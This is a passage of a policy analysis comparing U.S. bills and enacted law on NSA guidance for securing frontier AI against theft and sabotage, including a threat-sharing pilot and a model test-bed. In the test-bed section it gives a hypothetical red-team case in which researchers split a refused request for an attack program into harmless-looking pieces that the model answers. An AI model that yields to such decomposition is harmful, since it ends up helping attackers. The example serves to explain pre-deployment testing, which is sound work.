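Young and Kelly introduced S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on November 19, 2025. It replaces the playbook with "security guidance" and drops the analysis of government involvement, the hypothetical project, and the rule of construction. Dropping the rule makes sense because there was no longer a finding about government oversight to misread. *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, does not explain the change. The sponsors may have thought the analysis too controversial, or outside the job of an office that writes security advice.

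Dropping the project made the rest of the bill more useful to developers. In the House version, the specific security measures appear only in the description of the hypothetical government facility. S. 3202 moves most of them into the guidance for real companies, which would have to cover procedures to protect model weights, ways to reduce insider threats (including personnel vetting), control of access to networks, and measures against espionage. A developer could expect the Senate's guidance to explain how to screen a new engineer, while the House's playbook might explain only how the government would screen its own.

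The Senate bill's guidance would help protect AI systems, the computers they run on and the wider AI supply chain from sabotage as well as theft by "foreign threat actors". The supply chain includes models, the computing environments for training and running them, training and test data, and software frameworks. For example, a foreign intelligence service could hide a flaw in a free software library that several developers use for training, and ruin months of work at all of them without entering any of their networks. S. 3202 would require the NSA to identify the parts of the supply chain where such an attack would do real damage.

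S. 3202 would require the director to "develop and disseminate" the guidance. The detailed best practices would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. Under the House bill, the NSA could classify the detailed material, and the unclassified portion would only need to be general.

The NSA would also prepare classified materials for "security briefings for service providers". This provision comes closer than anything in H.R. 3919 to giving companies secret intelligence about the threats they face. The bill doesn't define "service provider". The term most likely means a cloud company that rents computers to AI developers, though it might also include a developer that sells access to its models. The bill also doesn't order anyone to give the briefings, and it doesn't provide clearances for the people who would attend.

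The Senate sponsors kept the interviews, roundtables and facility visits but restricted the document review to "publicly available" industry documents. Under the House version, the NSA could also ask for internal documents, such as a company's report on a past break-in. The restriction should reassure companies that do not want to give trade secrets to an intelligence agency. But public frameworks mostly describe what a company has promised to do, so the NSA would have to learn from interviews and visits whether the company had done it.

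The Senate bill expands the group of outside experts to include national laboratories and university research centers. The director would also consult other agencies as appropriate, including the Commerce Department's export control office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. His reports to Congress would be due after 180 and 365 days. The bill lacks the House bill's clause on advisory committees, so the NSA might have to be more careful in setting up its expert panels.

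Like the House bill, S. 3202 would not authorize tests of developers' defenses. Neither its list of measures nor its list of ways to learn about developers includes attempts to break in, and a visit under the Senate bill would reveal no more than one under the House bill.

Press coverage mostly missed these differences. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* and a November report in MeriTalk both described the Senate's guidance as a playbook, and neither reported that the Senate version omitted the government project.

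### Supporters, critics and the last recorded actions

Both bills had bipartisan sponsors and a little outside support. Americans for Responsible Innovation backed H.R. 3919, and With Honor Action, a group that works with military veterans in politics, endorsed both versions in *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). With Honor Action's chief executive, Rye Barcott, argued that the United States had to stay ahead in AI to set the standards for using it responsibly. The sponsors' announcements listed no endorsements from AI companies.

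The bills seem to have faced no organized opposition, perhaps because they required so little of anyone outside the NSA. Privacy groups do distrust the agency's work on AI. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in April 2024 for records about its use of AI, according to FedScoop, but that lawsuit did not concern advice to developers.

A post on Coyle's blog, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026), criticized S. 3202 for not calling the guidance voluntary, and predicted broad support from both parties once the sponsors clarified this. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the bill neither requires companies to follow the guidance nor penalizes them for ignoring it. But adding the word would have been easy, and it would have reassured companies that worry about advice gradually turning into rules.

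Coyle doubted that H.R. 3919 had enough support to win the two-thirds vote required under the House's fast-track procedure. According to Chemical Facility Security News, S. 3202 was not important enough to take up Senate floor time and was a better candidate for inclusion in the annual intelligence bill.

The bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* lists the last action on H.R. 3919 as its referral to the House Intelligence Committee on the day LaHood introduced it. For S. 3202, ModernAction records only the referral to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as proposed but not enacted. Those entries date from 2026, so both bills had gone months without a committee vote.

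### The playbook in the House intelligence bill

The playbook got further in another bill than it did in H.R. 3919. On September 8, 2025, Representative Rick Crawford, the House Intelligence Committee's chairman, introduced H.R. 5167, the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026. The committee met two days later and split 14 to 12 along party lines over several Democratic amendments. It then approved the amended bill by unanimous consent, according to its report on the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Section 411 of the approved text was titled "AI security playbook".

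Unanimous consent to a bill with dozens of sections is not strong evidence that every member wanted Section 411. The committee's two-sentence summary of the section covers the strategies against theft, the engagement with developers and the reports. It omits the hypothetical government project, so a House member who relied on the summary would not have known that the project was in the bill.

Section 411 of U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) copies H.R. 3919's five elements, definitions and rule of construction almost word for word. The committee extended the deadlines for the NSA's reports from 90 and 270 days to 180 days and one year, and added the consultation with other agencies. It also made two small edits to the description of the government project, changing "access control" to "network access control" and removing the reference to contingency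 and emergency response plans.

Young and Kelly's bill, which came two months later, has the same deadlines as Section 411, names the same agencies, uses the phrase "network access control" and contains no emergency plans. Their staff therefore probably worked from that section rather than from LaHood's original bill.

| | H.R. 3919, June 2025 | Section 411 of H.R. 5167, September 2025 | S. 3202, November 2025 |
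|---|---|---|---|
| What the NSA would write | AI Security Playbook | AI Security Playbook | Security guidance, which it must also disseminate |
| Stated purpose | Defense against theft | Defense against theft | Protection from theft or sabotage, including in the supply chain |
| Analysis of a government-run project | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule against reading in regulation or enforcement | Yes | Yes | No |
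| Company documents to review | Industry documents | Industry documents | Publicly available industry documents only |
| Classified briefing materials for service providers | No | No | Yes |
| Consultation with other agencies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days | 180 days and one year | 180 and 365 days |
| Authority for defense tests | None | None | None |

The committee filed its report on November 28, 2025, which put H.R. 5167 on the House calendar. House and Senate negotiators still had to agree on a single intelligence act for the year. The provision Congress enacted that December, Section 6601, created a duty to write security guidance.

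## Section 6601: the security guidance Congress enacted in December 2025

Section 6601 became law on December 18, 2025, when President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal 2026. It amends Section 6504, which established the center, to add the function of writing guidance to defend AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA must write and publish the guidance but can choose when to do so and who gets to read it.

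### The Senate's starting point

In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee, chaired by Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, approved a different proposal in its fiscal 2026 intelligence bill, S. 2342. Section 607 would have brought back the research test-bed that negotiators removed in 2024. In its report, published on July 29, the committee explained that the test-bed would support public-private partnerships on AI security with "frontier AI firms and researchers". The report does not mention guidance against theft.

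The sections that followed it in the bill mostly concerned how intelligence agencies buy and use AI. For example, the text from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) would have had the agencies' chief AI officers choose a computing environment for testing models before buying them. These provisions would have affected frontier developers as suppliers.

The committees therefore entered the negotiations with different plans for the center, the Senate's for a test-bed and the House's for the AI Security Playbook.

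### Whose wording prevailed

The negotiators did not publicly explain their choice. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* discusses the next section of the law, on how intelligence agencies use AI, but never mentions Section 6601. The best evidence is the text of Section 6601, most of which comes from the House.

Section 6601 requires the NSA director to identify three things, which match the first three elements of the playbook in the same order. The wording is often the same, so the two texts were probably not drafted independently. The House bill, as Congress printed it in November, refers to information that, "if accessed by threat actors", would "meaningfully contribute to progress made by the ...". The law refers to parts of AI development that, "if accessed by nation-state adversaries", would "contribute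 to progress made by nation-state ...".

Other parts look more like the Senate's work. Like the law, Young and Kelly's stand-alone bill, then less than a month old, called for "security guidance" and covered sabotage and the supply chain, while the House's playbook did neither. The negotiators may have borrowed from that bill, or the same Senate staff may have worked on both. The law also lets the NSA provide computing resources to its partners, which is probably what remains of the test-bed.

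The Senate Intelligence Committee doesn't seem to have thought this permission was an adequate replacement. Its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which Cotton reported in May, again included a test-bed.

The negotiators dropped everything else in the playbook, including the hypothetical government project, the visits to developers and the reports to Congress. When they cut a requirement from the Senate's bill, they often turned it into an instruction in the explanatory statement, as they did with a study of drones near the borders and an assessment of foreign spying on NASA. They did nothing similar for the test-bed or the playbook's reports, which suggests that they meant to drop them. The classified annex may contain instructions about the center, but the public can't check.

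The statement has some legal weight because Section 6003 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* gives it the same effect as a statement from a formal conference committee, the panel that traditionally settles differences between the chambers. Like the previous year's statement, it directs the executive branch to follow the committees' earlier reports. That probably doesn't revive the test-bed this time either, since the Senate's report mentioned the test-bed only in summarizing Section 607.

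### What the guidance must cover

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The new function is to write guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The director must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, focusing on problems unique to protecting it from theft or sabotage. The mention of sabotage fills the main gap in the House's playbook, but the sentence that creates the function refers only to theft. A director who wanted a short document could list sabotage among the vulnerabilities and offer little advice about it.

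The playbook would have covered vulnerabilities in data centers and "among advanced AI developers", while Section 6601 covers only those in the technologies. If a developer's managers approve every request to copy the weights without reading it, that is clearly a weakness in the developer, but less clearly one in a technology.

The director must also identify which parts of the AI supply chain, or of a model's development and use, would most help an adversary with access to them catch up with American AI or tamper with it. For example, developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training in case the computers crash. A spy who took a copy from the final week would have most of the finished model, and the developer might guard that copy less carefully than the version it sells. Years later, the developer might retire the model and forget that its weights are still on an old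 server. A review that followed the model from training to retirement should find both problems.

Finally, the director must identify strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from hostile states' cyber threats. These verbs match the original five functions in NIST's cybersecurity framework, which many companies already use, so security teams would recognize the structure. The structure suits sabotage better than theft, because a developer can replace corrupted training data with a clean copy but cannot take back weights that a foreign government has copied. Useful advice about theft would have to help the developer prevent it or notice it before the transfer finished.

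Section 6601 adds no definitions, so the director has to decide what counts as a nation-state adversary. Congress could have listed the countries, as the Senate Intelligence Committee had done in a provision on foreign influence. That provision named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and let the director of national intelligence add others.

The harder cases involve companies. Suppose a private Chinese company, possibly without orders from the Chinese government, distills an American model by sending it millions of questions through ordinary customer accounts. The House's definition of theft included the "exploitation of public interfaces", and its definition of threat actors was not limited to states, so the playbook would have covered this. Under Section 6601, the NSA could include distillation by treating the company as an arm of the state, or leave distillation out.

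The law doesn't mention insiders either. The guidance can cover an engineer who steals model weights for a bribe, since that is surely technology theft. But the law requires strategies only against "cyber threats", and screening employees doesn't clearly count as such a strategy.

### Who gets to read it

The director "shall publish" the guidance and "may update" it. He can share it "at unclassified or classified levels" with whichever agencies, research organizations and companies he considers appropriate. This wording seems to allow an entirely classified document, although publishing something usually means making it public. The NSA could post all of the guidance online, or it could send it to three large developers whose security chiefs have clearances and not to a start-up whose model is nearly as good.

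The following table compares the law with Section 411 of H.R. 5167, the version of the playbook that the House committee approved.

| | House playbook, Section 411 | Enacted law, Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the document | None, but a final report on it is due within a year | None |
| Reports to Congress | After 180 days and one year | None |
| Definitions | Covered AI technologies, technology theft and threat actors | None added |
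| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | Nation-state adversaries |
| Sabotage | Not required | Required among the vulnerabilities |
| Visits to developers' facilities | Required | Not mentioned |
| Insider threats | In the definition of theft and the description of the government project | Not mentioned |
| Analysis of a government-run project | Required | Dropped |
| Public version | Required for the final report | Optional |

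The House also assigned the playbook to the center "or successor office", a phrase that Section 6601 lacks. Section 6601 makes the guidance one of the center's functions, and the director may close the center starting in December 2027. If he did, he could argue that the duty had ended with it, although Congress would have at least six months' warning.

### Could a developer invite the NSA to break in?

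While writing the guidance, the director may collaborate with companies "on a voluntary basis" on "artificial intelligence model safety and security". If a developer asked the NSA to try to steal a dummy file from the servers where it stores its weights, and the NSA agreed, the test might count as collaboration, though the law does not explicitly authorize it.

A supporter of the test would point out that "collaborate" is a broad word and that the director decides what is appropriate. Since Congress mentioned computing resources, it must have expected the collaborators to do more than hold meetings. Theft of the weights is about the worst thing that can happen to a model's security. A staged theft would also show the NSA which defenses fail in practice, and the law requires it to identify vulnerabilities. The developer's consent answers the most obvious objection to an intelligence agency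 entering an American company's network.

An opponent would reply that the permission covers only work done "in developing the guidance", so a test would have to inform the NSA's general advice, not just help one developer. The phrase "model safety and security" also most naturally describes work on models, while a test of defenses targets networks, buildings and employees. The negotiators had removed the House's references to data centers, developers' vulnerabilities and facility visits, and if Congress was unwilling to require visits to developers' offices, it probably did not mean to authorize staged break-ins there.

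Section 6601 contains nothing like penetration testing, which tests a computer system's defenses. Congress asked for such testing explicitly elsewhere in the same act, in Section 6805, which is titled "Requiring penetration testing as part of the testing and certification of voting systems".

A developer can also consent only to an attack on its own network. If it rents servers from a cloud company, that company would have to agree as well. A real spy would try engineers' personal phones and email accounts, and their employer has no right to consent to that for them. Even inside the company's network, NSA testers would see the messages of Americans who knew nothing about the test. A law meant to allow such tests would probably limit what the agency could keep, and Section 6601 has no such limits.

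The opponent has the better argument about a test on a live network. Collaboration under Section 6601 suits a model test that the developer has agreed to much better, since researchers need computing resources to run a model and attack it.

As a middle option, the NSA could build a replica of the developer's storage system on its own computers, put a dummy file there and try to steal it. Nobody would enter the developer's network, and the NSA would be providing computing resources in a fairly literal sense. The exercise could reveal flaws in the system's design, but not that the developer forgot to close a former contractor's account or that its engineers fall for fake emails.

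Any of this would need a developer willing to take part, and taking part became legally riskier soon after Section 6601 passed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had set up a voluntary way for companies and the government to share information about cyber threats, and it protected companies from some lawsuits over what they shared. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act expired on January 30, 2026, and in April Congress was still considering whether to renew it. Given that uncertainty, a developer's lawyers might reasonably have advised it to wait.

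### The center's guidance so far

The center released its first unclassified guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document was mainly for organizations that run AI systems made by someone else. It advised them to harden the interfaces for accessing model weights and to keep the weights in isolated storage. In May 2025 the center and its partners published guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI, including ways to verify where the data came from.

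Both documents overlap with Section 6601, but advice for a hospital that has bought an AI system is of limited use to the company that trained it, because the company has far more to steal and faces more determined thieves.

In September 2026, the NSA published a warning about distillation, one way to copy a model's abilities, and in October it published guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. Judging by their subjects, each covers part of what Congress asked for, and the October guidance seems relevant to the law's requirement for strategies to respond and recover. It is unclear whether the NSA considers either document, or anything else it has issued, to be the guidance that Section 6601 requires.

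The Congressional Research Service's April 2026 overview describes the duty but mentions no guidance issued under it. This is weak evidence of delay, because the overview covers Section 6601 in one sentence and was published less than four months after enactment. The NSA may also have finished classified guidance and sent it to a few developers. The law requires no report to Congress and no public version, so outsiders may never learn whether the agency has complied.

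### A duty without a date

The obvious complaint about Section 6601 is that it gives the NSA no deadline. When an agency misses a deadline, its overseers have a reason to call a hearing. Without one, the NSA director can always answer that work is continuing, and he may well give priority to tasks that have deadlines. Congress set deadlines elsewhere in the same act. For example, it gave the director of national intelligence 120 days to report on whether to keep vetting people with inactive security clearances.

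The intelligence committees had also just seen an agency neglect a duty. The December 2024 law that established the center ordered the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later, the Senate Intelligence Committee and its House counterpart complained that the group still did not exist and that the intelligence agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". They gave the two officials 30 days to create it. Pressure from the committees, which had not worked for a year in the Ukraine case, is also the main way to enforce Section 6601.

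The best defense of the loose wording is that AI changes quickly. A list of dangerous capabilities or required safeguards written in 2025 could soon be out of date, and Congress is slow to amend laws. An agency with a tight deadline might also rush out general advice that developers already follow. Under Section 6601, the NSA can wait until it has learned something useful, and it can decide which systems and threats matter most.

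This is a good reason to leave out detailed definitions but not to leave out a deadline, because the NSA could publish a first edition by a fixed date and revise it later. If Congress was worried about rapid change, it should have required those revisions. The law says only that the director "may" make them, so he could publish one document in 2027 and never update it.

The House's timetable would have been manageable. Counting from enactment, the NSA would have had to send the committees a progress report by June 16, 2026, and a final report by December 18. In mid-November 2026, the agency would still have had a month to finish, but the committees would have had an outline of the playbook since June.

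## The Senate intelligence bill for fiscal 2027: threat sharing and a model test-bed

On May 20, 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved S. 4615, an intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 that would have the center warn individual developers of specific threats, such as an intelligence service that has just opened accounts to copy a developer's newest model. The guidance that Section 6601 requires is poorly suited to such warnings. Section 701 of the new bill would create a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI companies that serve the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. Section 704 would restore the research test-bed that negotiators removed in 2024 and let researchers use it to test models before release.

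### Which companies could join the pilot

The Senate Intelligence Committee's text would give the NSA director 180 days after enactment to establish the pilot through the center. Only a "covered person" could take part. The bill defines the term as a non-federal person who is a United States citizen, who develops, deploys or operates AI models or "critical enabling infrastructure", and who provides that service to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department.

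Read literally, the citizenship requirement would exclude every frontier developer, including OpenAI, because companies are not usually citizens. Some federal laws do treat them as citizens for limited purposes, such as deciding which court can hear a lawsuit. The requirement might still allow an American who personally ran a small AI service for the Army to qualify. The drafters can't have meant this, because other parts of Section 701 refer to a covered person's employees and their security clearances. They probably meant "United States person", a common term in intelligence law that includes companies incorporated in the United States.

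The NSA's lawyers would almost certainly read the definition to include companies, and would then have to decide which companies count as American. A developer incorporated in Delaware with a foreign parent might or might not qualify. Negotiators could avoid the question by specifying what kind of company they mean.

The requirement to serve the government would matter more in practice. A developer that sold only to hospitals and banks could not join, even if its weights were as valuable to a foreign state as a Pentagon supplier's. It is unclear whether a developer would qualify if its model reached the Pentagon only inside another contractor's product. The restriction is practical in one respect, because government suppliers are more likely to have cleared employees and secure rooms for reading classified material. But the NSA can already help many of these companies through the Collaboration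 Center, and most of the developers it cannot help now would still be excluded.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the pilot as being for "frontier" AI developers. The bill's definition covers only companies that do government work, but it would also include small AI companies and cloud providers that serve the Pentagon.

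The committee report partly makes up for the gap by directing the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to write a joint strategy for giving threat intelligence and defensive briefings to AI vendors, including model developers, and to academic and nonprofit researchers. Vendors would not need government contracts to receive this help. The committee said it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in how the government engaged AI companies about foreign spying. But instructions in a committee report do not have the force of law, and these set no deadline and give the NSA no part in the strategy.

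The director would have to set criteria for the pilot, and could consider a company's importance to national security, the quality of its own security, and whether it had cleared employees or was willing to have more of them. Section 701 would not speed up clearances. The committee wrote that faster clearances, or one-time access to secrets, would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to counter these threats, but it did not order any agency to grant them. It was evidently wary of shortcuts, since elsewhere in the same report it demanded an annual count of people who get access to secret intelligence without meeting the usual standards.

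The director could not exclude a company because of its political views or those of its employees, or choose participants in a way that gave one covered person a competitive advantage over another. The second rule would be hard to follow, because a warning about a flaw in a popular training tool is worth a lot to the company that gets it. If the large developers have staff with security clearances and a small rival doesn't, any sensible security criterion will favor the large ones. The director could reduce the problem by admitting every company that met the criteria and giving them all the same warnings, except when a threat concerned only one of them.

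### What the NSA could tell them

The pilot would cover both intelligence and "threat information", which the bill defines in five parts. One part is foreign attempts to get into a company's systems for illicit technology transfer, expressly including techniques for extracting a model's capabilities to build or improve a foreign one. This plainly covers distillation, while Section 6601 left open whether it was covered. Another part is sabotage of AI systems or their supply chain, including training data and software libraries. The definition also includes technical signs of a break-in, such as the address of a server that foreign hackers use.

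The two remaining parts go beyond attacks on developers. The NSA could tell companies how foreign adversaries use American AI to run influence campaigns, hack networks, design weapons or improve surveillance. The definition also covers observations from vendors and researchers, so the drafters seem to have expected them to share information with the NSA too.

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer orders a front company to open accounts with an American developer and collect millions of answers from its coding model. The message would be highly classified, because anyone who saw it would learn whose communications the NSA can read. Section 701 would require the director to write procedures for making such intelligence usable. The bill gives the example of a tear line, which separates the secret part of a report from a summary that people with a lower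 clearance, or none, may read. The summary might give the front company's name, its email addresses and the dates, but leave out how the NSA knows. The developer could then find the accounts, close them, and look for others that behaved the same way.

This would help a developer more than anything the center is now required to provide. In 2024 the negotiators dropped a weaker proposal that would have allowed but not required agencies to brief AI vendors on foreign threats. Section 701 has firmer wording, but it still does not require the NSA to share, because the director "shall" establish the pilot but only "may" authorize the sharing. The pilot's formal purpose is to find out whether sharing is feasible and advisable. A cautious director could set up the pilot on time, share little that was new, and report three years later that the risk to sources was too great.

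If the bill became law in December 2026, the pilot would have to begin by June 2027 and would end by June 2030. From December 2027, the director could close the center through which he is supposed to run the pilot. Section 701 does not mention a successor office.

### What a company could do with the intelligence

A participating company could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or mitigate malicious foreign activity that exploits access to American AI systems. For example, it could block an address or investigate an account, but could not tell a customer that foreign hackers had stolen from a competitor. Section 613 of the bill would also stop intelligence agencies from supporting offensive cyber operations by private groups that act without intelligence or presidential authority, so a company could not count on their help to retaliate.

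The company could share the intelligence only with other covered persons and with intelligence agencies, unless the director authorized wider sharing. This limit might be awkward during an attack. If the front company's traffic came through a small cloud provider with no government work, the developer would need permission before showing that provider the warning. It would also need permission to show it to CISA, which is not an intelligence agency, or to an outside security firm. Under good procedures, the director would grant such permissions in advance.

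In another respect the rule is oddly loose, because it would let a company pass intelligence to any covered person, including one that had never joined the pilot or agreed to its handling rules. Ordinary secrecy laws would prevent that for classified intelligence, but much of the pilot's purpose is to produce versions with a lower classification or none.

The center could use the sharing arrangements only to pass on intelligence and threat information, not to set "standards, requirements, or best practices governing artificial intelligence development or deployment". Companies have some reason to want this limit, because even informal advice from the NSA might start to work like a rule. A developer that ignored the advice and then had its weights stolen would have a hard time explaining itself to Congress or its insurers. But threat information is hard to separate from advice. If the center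 tells a developer that hackers are getting in through a certain kind of remote login, the warning implies a recommendation. The center could state the recommendation explicitly in the Section 6601 guidance, which it can classify.

Because the pilot can only pass on information, it also can't include a staged break-in to test a developer's defenses, even if the developer asks for one. However, the developer could use the intelligence to plan its own test. Its security staff could imitate the methods of the service targeting it, which would be a much better test than a generic one. If the developer hired private testers, it would probably need the director's permission to share the intelligence with them.

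### Customers' conversations and the NSA

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and developers keep records of many of these conversations. The NSA, whose main business is intercepting communications, would now have regular, secret dealings with those developers.

Suppose the developer finds the front company's ten accounts and 40 others that send similar questions. It gives the NSA a file on all 50, including the conversations. Four of the accounts belong to American students who happened to use the same software as the front company. The NSA now has what the students wrote, although it did not target them and nobody ordered the developer to hand over their conversations.

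Section 701 protects the secrets the NSA shares better than the personal information it receives. Its most important privacy safeguard is a rule of construction under which nothing in the section authorizes collecting intelligence on "United States persons" unless another law already does, so the NSA could not treat the pilot as a new surveillance power. But an agency lawyer could argue that accepting a file from a willing company is not "collection." The section also does not override existing privacy laws, which may bar a developer from handing over some conversations.

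The director would also have to consult the civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence while planning the pilot, but could disregard the officer's advice. A final report to the intelligence committees would assess whether the privacy safeguards had been adequate. It would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and would not be due until 90 days before the pilot ended.

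The bill limits what companies may do with the NSA's intelligence without setting similar limits on what the government may do with the companies' information. It does not require companies to remove customers' names, or the NSA to delete conversations that turn out to be irrelevant. The NSA's existing rules on Americans' information would still apply. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did require companies to remove personal information they knew was unrelated to a threat. Congress could add the same requirement to Section 701 without making the pilot much less useful.

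Another clause exempts what companies share from public-records laws and preserves its trade secret protection. Few companies would share much without this exemption, but it also makes it unlikely that the four students would find out. If they did, the clause would not protect a company from a lawsuit by them.

In additional views attached to the report, Cotton and four other Republicans on the committee complained that intelligence agencies had drifted into purely domestic work under President Biden. Section 506 of their bill would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons. The pilot has no such ban. The difference is defensible because every part of the definition of threat information concerns foreign activity, but at an American AI company, evidence of that activity will often be mixed with data from Americans' accounts.

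### How a model would go through the test-bed

Section 704 would have the center offer academic and private researchers a subsidized test-bed for AI security research. The bill gives no public figure for the subsidy. Most of the wording comes from the 2024 proposal, but the reference to "pre-deployment testing" is new.

Suppose a developer plans to release a newly trained model in two months and agrees to make it available for testing. Two university researchers accept the center's terms of use. Working in the center's secure environment, they ask the model for a program that would break into a company's payroll system, and it refuses. They then split the task into twelve requests that look harmless, and it answers all of them. The developer can now improve its safeguards before any foreign hacker can try the same method.

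As in the 2024 bill, a model would enter the test-bed only if its developer agreed, and the developer would not have to delay a release to wait for results. The developer could presumably set conditions, such as which researchers may use the model and whether they get the weights. It would have good reason to restrict access, because the researchers could include a rival developer's employees. The 2024 bill referred to "qualified independent third-party researchers", but Section 704 refers only to private sector and academic researchers. Other federal agencies could also use the test-bed if they covered the cost.

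The researchers would see the results first and could publish them, under the same limits as in the 2024 bill. The exception for proprietary information would matter more now, because almost everything about an unreleased model is proprietary, sometimes even its existence. The researchers in the example might be unable to publish anything until the model is released.

Section 704 does not require researchers to report their findings to the center, nor does it give the developer a right to see them before they are published. The center would probably add both to its terms of use. It would need the findings because the director would have to share guidance based on the tests. This guidance, which developers could ignore, would cover security threats to the models and ways foreign actors could use them for hacking, weapons design or surveillance.

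The bill describes the guidance as an incentive for developers to take part, but it may be a weak one. Large developers have their own testers and can hire more. They lack the NSA's knowledge of what foreign intelligence services are trying to do with AI, which the agency could share, but the bill provides only for "relevant guidance".

A developer might also wonder what else the NSA would do with the findings, since the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. If researchers found a way to make a popular model reveal its users' files, some NSA officials might want to keep it for spying. Government agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Section 710 of the bill would have the NSA evaluate whether that process identifies flaws in AI well enough. Section 704 itself does not forbid the NSA to withhold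 a finding.

All of this is model testing. The two researchers learn that a user can persuade the model to write an attack program, but nobody tests whether the model can be stolen. A thief could still copy it from the developer's servers even if it passed every test in the center's environment. Section 704 mentions consent only for providing access to a model, which would not allow anyone into the developer's networks or offices.

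### How Section 704 fits the current law

Section 704 would amend Section 6504, the law that established the center, but its amending instructions do not match the law's current text. They seem to have been written, at least in part, for the version Congress enacted in 2024, before Section 6601 changed it.

The original text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, listed the center's functions in three numbered paragraphs, the third of which let the director add other functions. In 2025, Section 6601 inserted the guidance against theft as paragraph (3) and moved the clause on other functions to paragraph (4), as the text in AGORA shows. Section 704 would renumber paragraph (3) as (4) and insert the test-bed as a new paragraph (3), which would have worked with the original list but would leave the current one with two paragraphs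 numbered (4).

| Provision of Section 6504 | Place in current law | Place after Section 704 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance against counter-AI techniques | (c)(1) | (c)(1) |
| Secure adoption for the NSA's usual clients | (c)(2) | (c)(2) |
| Test-bed | None | (c)(3) |
| Guidance against theft | (c)(3) | (c)(4) |
| Other functions | (c)(4) | (c)(4) |
| Rules for the test-bed | None | (d) |
| Details of the guidance against theft | (d) | (f) |
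| Conditions for closing the center | (e) | (e) |

Some cross-references would then point to the wrong place. The paragraph on theft requires the center to write its guidance "in accordance with subsection (d)", which would now contain the rules for the test-bed. Subsection (f), which details that guidance, would refer three times to guidance under "subsection (c)(3)", which would now be the paragraph on the test-bed.

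The evidence is mixed on whether the drafters used the older text. Section 704 would reletter subsection (d) as (f), which would have left a gap in the original law, because it had no subsection (e). The current law has one, so the letters would run from (a) to (f) with none missing, though out of order on the page. Perhaps the drafters updated some instructions and forgot others. Or they may have planned to insert two subsections and then dropped one. The 2024 Senate bill, as AGORA reproduces it, had two subsections about the test-bed, one on its terms and one on access to proprietary models.

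The new paragraph also contains the phrase "for pre-deployment testing of to proprietary third-party models". The 2024 sentence offered access "to proprietary third-party models", so someone apparently inserted the words about testing and forgot to delete "to". Section 701 also mistakenly refers to paragraph (2) for the date when the pilot ends, which is in paragraph (3).

The most obvious leftover from the 2024 bill is an instruction to use, as far as practicable, resources provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The committee approved S. 4615 sixteen months later. The 2024 bill identified the order by date and the new one identifies it by number, so somebody revised the citation but left it in. The instruction would probably do little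 harm, but it would not give the center a dependable source of computing power. Resources that agencies set up under the order may still exist, and if they don't, the director could say that using them is not practicable.

The numbering errors probably wouldn't cancel any duty either. Courts and agencies usually read obvious drafting errors the way Congress must have intended, and Congress plainly didn't mean to abolish the guidance against theft by renumbering it. But that guidance already has no deadline, and confusion about which rules apply to it would give a slow agency another excuse for delay. Congress could easily fix the errors by making the test-bed paragraph (4) and the clause on other functions paragraph (5), then putting the test-bed's rules in a new subsection (e) and the closing conditions in (f).

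### The committee's vote and the dissents

The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3. All nine Republicans voted for it, along with Warner, now the vice chairman, and four other members from the Democratic side. Young and Kelly, who had introduced the Senate bill on security guidance six months earlier, both voted yes. Ron Wyden of Oregon, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jon Ossoff of Georgia voted no.

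The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained Sections 701 and 704 in one sentence each. It gave no reason for reviving a test-bed that negotiators had dropped two years in a row. In the committee leaders' public statements, in JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*, Cotton emphasized collecting foreign intelligence, and Warner praised the bill's support for and oversight of the intelligence agencies' own use of AI. Neither statement was about protecting AI developers.

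No senator objected to either section in a published dissent. Wyden and Heinrich wrote that they had opposed the bill because of certain classified activities and because the committee prevented debate on them. Ossoff added no views to the report.

Wyden wrote that the majority had refused even to let him discuss two amendments on secret activities, which Cotton had ruled late, and that the bill left out whistleblower protections the committee had approved in earlier years. Both points bear on the pilot because much of it would be secret. If the NSA misused the conversations that companies gave it, the public would depend on the committee to find out, and the committee might depend on an NSA employee willing to come forward.

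## The House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 and where the two bills stand

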